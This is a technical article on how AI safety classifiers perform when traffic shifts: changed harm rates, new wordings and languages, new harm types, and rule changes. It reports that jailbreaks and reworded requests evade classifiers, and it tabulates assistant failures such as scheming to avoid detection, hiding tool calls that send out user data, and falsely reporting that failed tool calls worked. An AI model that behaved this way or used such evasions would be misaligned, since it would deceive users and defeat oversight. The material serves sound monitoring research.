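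Correcting for the share does not correct for unrepresentative harmless examples in the test set. At the same 2% share, the detector's precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% against harmless runs chosen to be difficult. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a larger gap, with a false positive rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. An operator who takes f from an unrepresentative set will miscalculate precision even if they know the harmful share exactly.

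One option is to train on the natural share of harmful requests. In *TWGuard*, this gave higher precision and a lower false positive rate than training on balanced classes, with slightly lower recall. Precision was higher at most levels of recall, so a different threshold alone does not explain the improvement.

### When the mix changes too

A rise in harmful requests is a pure label shift only if the additional requests resemble the existing harmful ones. Few real causes produce such a rise. For example, a chatbot that stops asking for a phone number probably attracts scammers, who open many accounts, more than it attracts people with other harmful aims.

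Suppose 8,000 of the example filter's 10,000 harmful requests a day are of a kind it catches 98% of the time, and the other 2,000 are scams, which it catches 58% of the time. Overall recall is 90%. If scams increase by 20,000 a day and nothing else changes, the harmful share rises to about 3%, but recall falls to 69%, well below the limit of 80%. Because of the extra misses, the filter flags only about 30,300 requests, and the black box formula underestimates the harmful share at 2.3%.

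Recall can differ even more between kinds of harmful request. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) treats a model's refusals as a harm detector. These refusals caught 64.8% of harmful prompts with superficial wording changes, but only 4.7% of those framed persuasively.

The estimated share also depends on what the operator assumes has stayed the same. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) compare the label-shift assumption with the assumption that a given score still corresponds to the same probability of harm. On the day with 36,700 flags, the label-shift assumption gives a share of 3%, while the other gives 1.85%, the same as EM after one round. They used both assumptions to estimate the weekly share of toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and got a range of estimates for each site. The choice of assumption matters less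 when the classifier is more accurate.

An operator can avoid the choice by labeling a random sample of traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform that does this daily, using a language model to label the sample. The platform uses its classifiers' risk scores to guide the sampling, then reweights the results to represent all traffic. An operator can also use a labeled sample to check recall. In the scam example, a simple random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about 300 harmful ones, and the filter would have missed about 94 of them, compared with 30 at its old recall.

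## What if familiar harms arrive in new wording or languages?

Familiar harms in new wording or a new language are a covariate shift. A fixed classifier tolerates this shift if it already handles the texts that become more common. In the tests below, recall on harmful requests fell by between almost zero and 60 percentage points when the requests came in a new form.

### The B-fold bound

A fixed classifier gives the same text the same score every time. If the correct labels also stay the same, its chance of error on a given text, e(x), doesn't depend on how common the text is. The overall error rate is an average of these chances, weighted by the probability of each text:

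error rate = Σ p(x) e(x)

If no text becomes more than B times as common, each term in the sum grows by a factor of at most B, so the error rate does too.

The argument also applies to harmful texts alone, where it limits the miss rate, and to harmless texts alone, where it limits the false positive rate. B can differ between the two groups. If people change how they ask for harmful things but not harmless ones, recall can fall while the false positive rate stays the same.

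Suppose the example filter, which has an overall recall of 90%, catches 95% of harmful requests in plain wording and 50% of those in unusual wording. The share of harmful requests in unusual wording then rises from one ninth to one half.

| Wording | Share before | Share after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8/9 | 1/2 | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Unusual | 1/9 | 1/2 | 5.6% | 25.0% |
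| All harmful requests | 1 | 1 | 10.0% | 27.5% |

Recall falls to 72.5%, so the miss rate is 27.5%. Unusual wording has become 4.5 times as common, so the bound allows a miss rate of up to 45%. The actual rate is lower because nearly half of the original misses were in plain wording, which became rarer. It would reach the bound only if every original miss had been in unusual wording.

An operator who knows the recall for each kind of wording can show that the filter tolerates a larger shift than the bound guarantees. This filter's recall falls to the 80% minimum when unusual wording makes up a third of harmful requests. The bound uses only the overall miss rate, so it guarantees at least 80% recall only up to a share of two ninths.

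The same calculation works for false alarms. If the harder of the two chemistry question sets in *Constitutional Classifiers* made up 6% of harmless chemistry traffic, the false positive rate would rise from 1.5% to about 3% with no change in recall.

### Texts outside the training support

B is not finite for a text that could not have occurred in training. The classifier's recall on such texts could be anything from 0 to 100%, so only their share of harmful requests limits how far overall recall can fall. If a fraction u of harmful requests arrives in a language that the training data lacked, and the rest are distributed as before, the example filter's recall is at least 0.9 × (1 − u). At u = 10% this minimum is 81%, so the filter would stay within its limit even if it missed every harmful request in the new language. At u = 12% the minimum is about 79%, and the filter might not stay within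 its limit.

This kind of average can hide a language in which the filter has no recall. Users who search for gaps will move to that language, which raises u.

### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that still applies when B is infinite. It relates a classifier's error in the target domain (deployment) to its error in the source domain (training):

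ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

- ε_S(h) is the source error, the share of inputs from the training distribution that classifier h gets wrong.
- d is a measure of the difference between the two sets of inputs. Let H be the class of classifiers from which the developers chose h, such as all linear classifiers on certain features. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some inputs. For each pair, compare how often they disagree in training and in deployment. The largest difference for any pair is ½d.
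- λ is the error in training plus the error in deployment of the classifier in H for which this sum is lowest. If λ is large, no classifier in H works well in both places.

With a source error of 2%, a ½d of 5% and a λ of 1%, the error in deployment is at most 8%.

The bound does not require covariate shift, so it still holds if the correct labels change, though λ may rise. An operator can also estimate the divergence, d, without labels by training a second classifier to tell training texts from deployment texts. The better it separates them, the larger the divergence.

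But the estimate needs a great deal of text. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error:

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabeled texts from each distribution, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of H, which measures how flexibly its classifiers can label a set of points. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs, a plausible size for a probe on a language model's activations, has a VC dimension of 4,097. With a million texts from each distribution and δ = 5%, the term is about 1.4, and since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing.

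A new language makes the bound uninformative even with unlimited data. A simple classifier can separate Tamil from English almost perfectly, so ½d is close to 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. The safety classifier could still work in Tamil. If its developers built it on a multilingual model, much of what it learned in English may carry over.

The bound also covers all errors together, so it is as poor a guide as accuracy when harm is rare. It is more useful when applied to harmful texts alone. λ is then zero if H includes a classifier that flags everything, because that classifier misses no harmful text. In the wording example, ½d is at most 1/2 − 1/9, or 39%, which limits the miss rate to 49%, compared with 45% under the B-fold bound. However, using the bound this way requires a sample of harmful texts from live traffic, and the operator needs labels to find them.

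### Why unlabeled data cannot give a guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined whether any algorithm that learns from labeled training inputs and unlabeled deployment inputs could do without some of these conditions. They showed that covariate shift does not guarantee success, even when combined with either similar training and deployment inputs or the existence of a classifier that works well on both.

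One of their examples shows why the first pair of conditions is too weak. The inputs are evenly spaced points on a line, alternating between points that occur only in training, all labeled 0, and points that occur only in deployment, all labeled 1. No point changes its label, so covariate shift holds. Any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of the two sets, so d is tiny. A classifier that makes no errors on the training data labels every point 0 and gets almost every deployment point wrong. λ is close to 1, which would reveal the problem, but nobody can calculate λ without deployment labels.

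The training and deployment points do not overlap in this example, but the result is the same if every point has at least a very small probability in both distributions. B is then finite but enormous, so a shift can technically stay inside the training support and still make the classifier fail.

Real language is less contrived than this. The nearest equivalent is a harmful request worded almost exactly like the harmless requests in the training data. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but a classifier can still succeed in a particular case, and Ben-David, Lu and colleagues write that adaptation works in practice. A labeled sample of the new wording is therefore more useful to an operator than a measurement showing that the new wording resembles the old.

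Retraining without new labels doesn't avoid the problem. The paper shows that reweighting the training examples can greatly improve the classifier on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available data.

### The smallest shift that breaks a limit

The bounds above start with the size of a shift and limit the resulting error. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, start with the worst acceptable performance and ask how small a shift would be enough to reach it. They argue that people can judge a tolerable error rate more easily than a plausible size of shift. Their measure, stability, is:

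I = the smallest D(Q‖P) for which the average of R under Q is at least y

P is the original distribution, Q is a shifted one, R is the loss for an input, and y is the limit on average loss. D(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of Q ln(Q/P) over all inputs or groups of inputs. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

For the example filter, let R be the miss rate for each kind of wording and let y be 20%. The smallest shift that reaches this limit raises the share of unusual wording from one ninth to one third, so stability is ⅓ ln 3 + ⅔ ln 0.75, or about 0.17. A second filter catches 92% of plain requests and 74% of unusual ones. Its overall recall is also 90%, so the two filters would look equal in a test that reported only overall recall. But the second filter reaches the limit only when unusual wording makes up two thirds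 of harmful requests, so its stability is 0.87.

Namkoong and colleagues tried the measure on health survey data with three models that predicted whether a low-income person had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. The models' error rates on 2015 data were all between 14.9% and 15.3%, but their stability differed. With a limit of 44%, it was 0.64 for gradient-boosted trees, 0.71 for a random forest and 0.97 for logistic regression.

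On data from later years, the boosted trees became much less accurate, while the other two models stayed about as accurate as before. The boosted trees had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, and the distribution of that number changed. Moving the threshold would have recovered only part of the loss, because the model also ranked people less well. The stability measure had identified the weakest model before the shift. But the random forest scored lower on stability than logistic regression and did about as well in later years, so the measure is better at finding a fragile model than at ranking robust ones.

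Like the B-fold bound, the stability measure covers only shifts within the support of P, because the KL divergence is infinite if Q contains inputs that are impossible under P. In the health survey, the researchers considered shifts in only ten core variables, such as employment and health status. An operator could similarly group requests by language, length and type of wording, but the calculation would leave out any language missing from the test data.

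### Evidence on rewording

The cleanest way to test rewording is to change the form of harmful requests while keeping their intent, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) did in *AdaptiveGuard*. LlamaGuard-8B, one of Meta's classifiers, flagged 72% of their 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. When they altered all 100 prompts in three different ways, it flagged 50%, 20% and 12% of the altered versions. With 100 prompts in each set, the margins of error are 6 to 10 percentage points, far too small to explain the two larger falls. The test included no harmless prompts, so the false positive rate is unknown.

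Retraining can repair such a loss, but a classifier that needs retraining has not tolerated the shift. When Yang and colleagues updated LlamaGuard on new attacks, it took between 4 and 44 update steps to reach its best detection rate, with a median of 4.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Accuracy was lower on the new prompts. The gap was 6.5 percentage points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, 40.6 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 57.2 for Qwen3Guard-8B.

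These gaps don't measure lost recall, because about 62% of the prompts in the public set are harmful, compared with about 93% in the new one. A classifier that rarely flags anything will be less accurate on the new set even if its recall is the same on both. Young also reports each classifier's accuracy on all harmful prompts and on all harmless prompts, which is enough to calculate recall on each set to within a few points. Recall is given as a range below because Young doesn't list the results for the ten harmless new prompts separately.

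| Classifier | Fall in accuracy (points) | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy with little or no loss of recall, so nearly all of that drop comes from the change in the share of prompts that were harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B did lose recall, but both still caught at least as large a share of the new harmful prompts as LlamaGuard-3-8B did, and probably a larger one. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's recall held steady at about 50%, which is too low for most purposes. A small drop in accuracy is therefore a reason to choose a classifier only if its recall was adequate to begin with. Ten harmless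 prompts are too few to show whether the new wording also raised the false positive rate.

The cause of the losses is less clear than their size. Young suggests that developers may have trained some classifiers on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it. If they did, those classifiers' original scores were inflated, which accounts for part of the fall. Young also wrote the new prompts and may have favoured styles likely to evade the classifiers. Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt labelled as malicious intent in a professional setting is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). Many operators would want their system to answer it, so a classifier that lets it through may simply follow a different policy.

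Comparing results between datasets is similarly difficult. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for five fixed classifiers on eight sets of prompts. LlamaGuard 3's scores ranged from 54% to 99.5%, but F1 depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. With the same recall and false positive rate, the example filter would have an F1 of 94% on a balanced test and 62% on traffic with 1% harmful requests.

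F1 scores can still give some evidence about wording when two classifiers' scores move in opposite directions. From the Aegis dataset to WildJailbreak, the F1 of IBM's GraniteGuardian rose from 88% to 97%, while that of Google's ShieldGemma-9B fell from 77% to 60%. If a classifier's error rates stay constant, its F1 rises and falls with the share of harmful texts in the dataset. A different harmful share therefore cannot explain both changes, and at least one classifier's recall or false positive rate must have changed.

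### Other languages and mixed languages

Young tested only English prompts, but cites earlier studies in which classifiers consistently did worse in other languages. Worse performance can mean lower recall, more false alarms or both, and the remedy depends on which of these occurs.

Suppose a classifier ranks Tamil requests as well as English ones but gives all Tamil requests lower scores. At the English threshold, its recall and false positive rate will both be lower in Tamil than in English. Lowering the threshold for Tamil alone corrects both without changing the weights. If only the harmful requests receive lower scores, their scores overlap more with those of harmless requests. Lowering the threshold then restores recall only by blocking a larger share of harmless requests than in English.

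The operator needs labeled Tamil examples to tell these cases apart. About 400 harmful requests are enough to measure recall to within 5 percentage points, but measuring a false positive rate near 1% requires a far larger sample of harmless requests.

Another option is to translate requests into English before scoring them, which also leaves the weights unchanged and moves the inputs closer to the training data. But translation can lose the slang or insult that made a message harmful, or add an alarming word that wasn't in the original. The operator therefore has to test the translator and classifier together, again with separate figures for recall and false positives.

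Messages that mix languages are harder to handle. Setting a threshold for each language assumes that every message is in a single language that software can identify. A classifier with good recall in Tamil and in English may also have poor recall on sentences that combine them, or on Tamil written in Latin letters. Unless similar text appeared in training, these messages lie outside the support of the training data, even though both languages lie inside it.

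The effect of wording can also depend on the language. Young cites an evaluation of language models in ten languages. In widely used languages, the models were safer under ordinary requests but more vulnerable to attacks. Although the evaluation tested models rather than the classifiers around them, it is still a reason to test a classifier on varied requests in each language, not only on translations of plain ones.

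### Length and format

Long inputs can produce many false alarms. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, some language models labeled 60–70% of sentences harmful when at most 40% were. Even if these models caught every harmful sentence, they must have wrongly flagged at least a third of the harmless ones.

An operator whose classifier works best on short messages might split a long document into pieces and block the document if the classifier flags any of them. This changes the error rates even if the classifier handles every piece as well as before. With 20 pieces, a false positive rate of 1% per piece and independent errors, the operator would block 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of harmless documents. To keep that rate at 1.5%, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the false positive rate per piece was about 0.08%, which would reduce recall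 on each piece. Errors on pieces of the same document are probably not independent, so the true rate may be lower than 18%, but splitting would still increase false positives.

Classifiers built on language models also depend on the template, the fixed instructions that surround each text. Young tested five classifiers on the same prompts with seven templates. Accuracy varied by only 1.0 percentage point for Qwen3Guard-8B but ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% for Google's ShieldGemma-2B. The share of harmful prompts was constant, so it cannot explain the difference, but the figures do not separate recall from false positives.

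Qwen3Guard-8B was the least sensitive of the five classifiers to the template, yet its accuracy fell the most on the new prompts. This is a counterexample to Young's proposal that a classifier's tolerance of different templates may indicate how well it handles new prompts. An operator should therefore test each kind of change separately.

Some classifiers do not always return a verdict. In the same tests, Nemotron-Safety-8B answered as a chatbot would, instead of classifying the prompt, in 13.6% of cases, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and passed 12.5% as safe, which leaves about 38% without a readable verdict. If the surrounding software blocked every request without a readable verdict, the model's recall would rise from 49.9% to 87.5%, and its false positive rate would rise from 25.7% to 34.3%.

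## What if new kinds of harm appear?

A new kind of harm has no examples in the classifier's training data. A familiar harm in new wording still shares its subject and purpose with harmful training examples, but a new harm may look like ordinary text, and no training example was harmful for the same reason. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to create a music playlist, the software returns an error message, and the assistant replies that the playlist is ready. The reply is polite and about an innocent subject, and is harmful only because it is false. Examples of insults and dangerous instructions would not train a classifier to give it a high score.

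If the operator used to allow the harm, the policy has changed as well, and the event is partly a concept shift.

### The MOOD benchmark

Existing classifiers are hard to test on new harms because their developers trained them on vast safety datasets. An outside researcher would have to find several harms that those datasets lack, and developers would probably add them to the training data for the next version. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues published a benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), that avoids this problem. They trained their own classifiers on a restricted dataset that excluded several known types of failure.

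The prompts in the restricted dataset came from a public collection of chatbot conversations. One language model wrote replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and a second scored how harmful each reply actually was. Each of the seven test sets contains one type of failure. The table gives the recall of a classifier built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

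| Failure type | What the assistant does | Conversations | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | Harmful replies like those in training | 784 | 90.8% |
| Controlling replies | Subtly pushes users toward actions that hurt them | 1,499 | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters users instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers disguised requests | 583 | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 1,006 | 37.1% |
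| Hidden tool calls | Takes actions, such as sending out user data, without telling the user | 1,488 | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | Invents a tool or claims that a failed call worked | 1,458 | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 1,998 | 0.0% |

Average recall for the seven new types of harm is 31.3%. The 38.8% average that Feng and colleagues report also includes the familiar harms.

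The classifier flagged insecure code and missing tools less often than safe conversations. Lowering the threshold slightly would therefore probably flag a larger share of safe conversations than of these failures. Using a larger model didn't help detect insecure code either. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and recall on insecure code was 0.0% for all of them.

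Some of the seven types are newer than others. Jailbreaks are mostly familiar harms in an unfamiliar form, and without them the average falls to 28.9%. Controlling replies may also have been partly familiar. The researchers had a language model search a sample of training conversations for each type of failure, to check that the training data lacked it. The model flagged controlling replies in 7.8% of the sample and every other type in at most 2.9%. The researchers attribute most of these matches to the model's errors, but controlling replies also had the highest recall.

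The restriction applied only to the data used after pretraining, when a language model learns from a huge body of general text. Gemma's pretraining data presumably included text about flattery and software flaws. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly after pretraining, and the low recall supports this. The classifier may have had enough information to recognise insecure code, but no training example connected such code with harm.

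### Two detectors of unfamiliar input

A detector of unfamiliar input estimates how much a conversation differs from the training data, so it needs no examples of the new harm. Two such detectors improved recall in the MOOD tests.

The first uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text:

1. Train a language model to predict the safe training conversations, one token at a time.
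2. For a new conversation, record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next.
3. Average −ln p over all n tokens and take the exponential: perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p).

If every token in a 100-token conversation has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. Giving half of the tokens a probability of 1/20 raises it to 6.3, but giving only five tokens a probability of 1/1,000 raises it to just 2.7. This explains why the results show that perplexity helps to detect sycophantic replies, which contain flattering words throughout. A false report about a tool may differ from a true one in only a few tokens, which have little effect on the average.

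The second detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, relative to the group's spread in each direction:

1. Run the safe training conversations through the safety classifier. For each one, record the activations (the model's internal numerical values) in the last hidden layer at the last token.
2. Calculate the mean of these activations, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together.
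3. For a new conversation x with activations f(x), calculate d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)].

Suppose two activations vary independently across safe conversations, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A value 5 away from the mean then gives a distance of 5 for the first activation but only 0.5 for the second, where such values are common.

The scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances are typically between 50 and 100, and the classifier's raw scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues therefore combined them with a weight, λ:

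combined score = classifier score + λ × detector score

To use both detectors at once, they put the two scores on a common scale and averaged them. They used the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harms. They did not use any new harms to choose λ, since an operator would not have examples of them. They then set the threshold so that the combined score again flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

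### What the detectors add

With both detectors, the reported average recall rises from 38.8% to 45.7%. For the seven new types alone, it rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Jailbreaks account for 43% of that gain, with recall up from 46.3% to 70.0%. Recall also rises to 51.4% for scheming, 59.9% for sycophancy and 89.7% for controlling replies. It barely changes for the three hardest types, at 0.6% for insecure code, 0.7% for missing tools and 2.2% for hidden tool calls, which is slightly lower than before.

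Suppose the example filter, which has 90% recall on familiar harms, caught new harms at the average rates given earlier. Its overall recall would stay above the 80% limit until new harms made up about 17% of harmful requests without detectors, or about 20% with both detectors. If the new harm were insecure code, that share would be about 11% with or without the detectors.

An operator could get much of the detectors' benefit by lowering the classifier's threshold instead. If the classifier alone is allowed to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations rather than 1%, its reported average recall rises to 44.1%, close to the 45.7% with both detectors. The choice depends on which false alarms the operator can accept, because a lower threshold doubles them on ordinary traffic, while the detectors concentrate them on unfamiliar traffic.

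The gain also depends on the set-up. With Gemma 2 27B, adding both detectors raised the reported average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained this larger model poorly, because they used the same training settings for every size. The Mahalanobis detector without perplexity gave an average of 44.8% when it used the 9B classifier's activations at the last token. It gave between 39.3% and 40.0% when it used activations averaged over the whole conversation or taken from the model before its safety training.

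Adding more classifiers of the same kind did not help. Using the highest score from any of five classifiers to flag conversations gave slightly lower average recall than using one classifier. The five classifiers' scores were highly correlated, so they tended to miss the same conversations.

### False alarms on harmless unfamiliar text

Unfamiliar text is often harmless. To measure how often the classifier wrongly flags such text, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the classifier's training data, and kept the thresholds unchanged.

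| Method | Reported average recall | Swahili conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili samples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

With both detectors, the system would block nearly every harmless Swahili conversation. If the example filter did the same, it would exceed its false positive limit of 1.5% once Swahili made up about 0.5% of harmless traffic. Perplexity alone provides more than half of the gain in recall with far fewer false positives, so it is the better choice for an operator who expects unfamiliar languages and cannot adjust the detector.

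The classifier flags 0.0% of safe Swahili conversations, compared with 1% of safe English ones, but this may only mean that it gives lower scores to all Swahili text, including harmful text. The benchmark can't test this because it has no harmful Swahili conversations.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data reduced its false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no change in average recall. As a simplified example of how so few samples can have such a large effect, suppose that 10,000 training conversations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in one direction, and that Swahili conversations lie at 50, so their distance is 50. Adding 20 of them raises the standard deviation to about 2.4, which reduces the distance to about 20. But any harmful conversation that differs from the training data in the same direction also appears less unusual.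 Average recall would not show this, because none of the harmful test conversations are in Swahili.

The repair left the safety classifier's weights unchanged, but the researchers refitted the detector, a monitor around the classifier, with new data. The system therefore handled Swahili "without retraining" only in the sense that the classifier itself was not retrained. The repair also requires someone to find the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless, although 20 examples are far fewer than a new classifier would need.

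### Harmful text that looks ordinary

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that developers should model safe use and treat any large departure from it as a threat. Their system, T3, compares each prompt with about 40,000 safe ones and learns from no harmful examples. When its threshold is set to catch 95% of the offensive tweets in the OffensEval dataset, T3 wrongly flags 2.0% of safe prompts. PolyGuard, which has the fewest false alarms of the specialised safety models in that comparison, wrongly flags about 53%.

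This result is weak evidence about new harms, because the harmful examples are tweets while the safe ones are instructions written for chatbots. A system could separate them by style without recognising anything offensive. T3 does much worse when harmful prompts look like ordinary requests. At 95% recall, its two versions flag 58.5% and 67.0% of safe prompts on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and more than 80% on XSTest, a set built around harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A user can also ask in ordinary language for something the classifier was never trained to block. Ganguly and colleagues' argument that attacks must depart from natural language to work doesn't cover such requests, though it may hold for many jailbreaks.

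*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written by university researchers and staff at the Chinese security company Sangfor Technologies, studied threats that got past Sangfor's production safety classifier between April and June 2026. Three were familiar harms in new forms, such as requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The other three were new categories of harm: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. One harmful text tells readers to switch on an extractor fan during a gas leak, while its harmless counterpart tells them to open the windows and leave. Both texts have the same practical tone, so telling them apart requires knowing that a spark from the fan could ignite the gas.

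Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard's detector on these threats. It also uses Mahalanobis distance, but takes the smaller of two distances, one from the centre of the safe training examples and one from the centre of the harmful ones. Yang and colleagues designed the detector to find new jailbreaks, and in their own tests it identified 95.5% of unseen ones. In Ming and colleagues' tests, it flagged gambling but not the territorial claims or the dangerous advice.

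This account comes from a vendor comparing its own product with a rival method. The detector's failure is still plausible, because Yang and colleagues built it to recognise unusual forms. The scores for Sangfor's original classifier are harder to interpret. Its F1 was 22% on territorial claims, 61% on dangerous advice and 52% on gambling, while a filter that flagged everything would have scored 69%, 82% and 64%. But Ming and colleagues drew the tests largely from traffic that this classifier had mishandled, so it would presumably do better on a random sample.

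They also tested eight openly available classifiers. The results show that a harm can be new to one classifier and familiar to another. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had an F1 of 89% on dangerous advice and 84% on gambling, but 11% on territorial claims. The other seven scored between 0% and 27% on territorial claims. Some of these low scores may reflect different policies, since developers outside China may not consider it harmful to call Chongqing a South Korean city.

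Sangfor added a separate check for conversations that differ in meaning from the training examples. Its software converts each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the average distance to the ten most similar training examples. It keeps conversations whose average is higher than that of 99% of the training examples, then groups similar ones. People review a group once it has at least 30 conversations. This can reveal that users have started to discuss a new subject, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the conversations are harmful. In practice, Sangfor learned of new harm categories mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through.

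### More varied training data

Developers could train a classifier on many more kinds of harm before fixing its weights, hoping it would also recognise kinds it had not seen. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of their seven failure types to the training data and measuring recall on the rest.

Some of the types resemble each other, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. For example, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. The researchers therefore compared two arrangements. In the first, they trained a separate classifier on each added type and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six classifiers trained on the other types flagged it. In the second, they trained one classifier on all six other types together. Both arrangements benefit from similar types, so a better result for the second would suggest that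 variety itself helps. The table gives recall for Gemma 2 9B.

| Failure type left out | Original training data | Any of six classifiers | One classifier, six added types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
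| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

More varied training data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls, but made little or no difference to the other types. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because six classifiers that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%. The single classifier's average recall across the seven types is 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the detectors. For this model, more varied training data therefore worked better than the detectors, although part of the gain comes from similar types.

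More varied training did not help reliably across models. It improved detection of scheming in all six models. But with Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, recall on missing tools was 27.6% after training on hidden tool calls alone and 7.3% after training on all six other types. Recall on insecure code never exceeded about 10% for any classifier trained on the other six types.

New topics can be much easier for a classifier than new types of failure. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier trained without prompts on four risk topics. It recognised three of them about as well as when they were in the training data, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. The results probably differ from MOOD's because all four topics involve users asking for something harmful, so the requests may resemble other harmful requests.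 In most of the MOOD failures, the assistant does something harmful, and the user's request may be innocent.

Later versions of Sangfor's classifier give further evidence, because the company retrained it on one new threat after another. After the classifier was trained on three other threats, its F1 on gambling had risen only from 52% to 60%, but adding gambling examples raised it to 99%. Its F1 on requests disguised as mathematics rose from 58% to 69% after training on five other threats, then to 97% after training on examples of that disguise. The same small model could learn each threat from labeled examples, but examples of other threats helped much less.

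Another approach is to let the operator supply the harm categories with each input. According to *RSafe* (2025), classifiers trained on a fixed list of categories often miss harms outside it. RSafe trains a classifier to reason about whichever categories it is given, so an operator can add one without changing the weights. This only works for harms that someone has already identified and can describe.

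## What if the rules on what is harmful change?

Under concept shift, the correct label of a text changes while the text stays the same. A legislature may outlaw something that was legal, an operator may revise its policy, or researchers may discover that a common chemical is more dangerous than previously thought. The rules also change when a new operator adopts an existing classifier. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, give the example of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. An airline may therefore want to block replies that promise refunds, although a general-purpose safety classifier isn't meant to flag them.

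A fixed classifier that receives only the text cannot follow such a change, because its score for the text stays the same.

### The new error rate

Suppose the classifier used to be wrong on a share e of traffic, and the new rules reverse the correct label on a share q. Where a label reverses, a right verdict becomes wrong and a wrong verdict becomes right. Let m be the share of traffic on which the old verdict was wrong and the label has reversed. The classifier keeps e − m of its old errors and makes q − m new ones:

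new error = e + q − 2m

The new error lies between |q − e| and q + e, because m is at least zero and at most the smaller of e and q. With q = 2% and e = 1%, the range is 1% to 3%. If the old errors are unrelated to which labels changed, m is only 0.02% and the new error is 2.96%, almost the maximum. The new error is as low as 1% only if every old error was on a text whose label later changed. It can come close to that if the classifier's developers had stricter rules than the operator, who then adopts them.

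The range does not separate misses from false alarms. Suppose the operator of the example filter bans 5,000 daily requests that used to count as harmless, and the filter flags 1% of them. Or suppose the operator permits 5,000 of the 10,000 daily requests that used to count as harmful, and the filter flags 90% of them.

| Rules | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1.0% | 48% |
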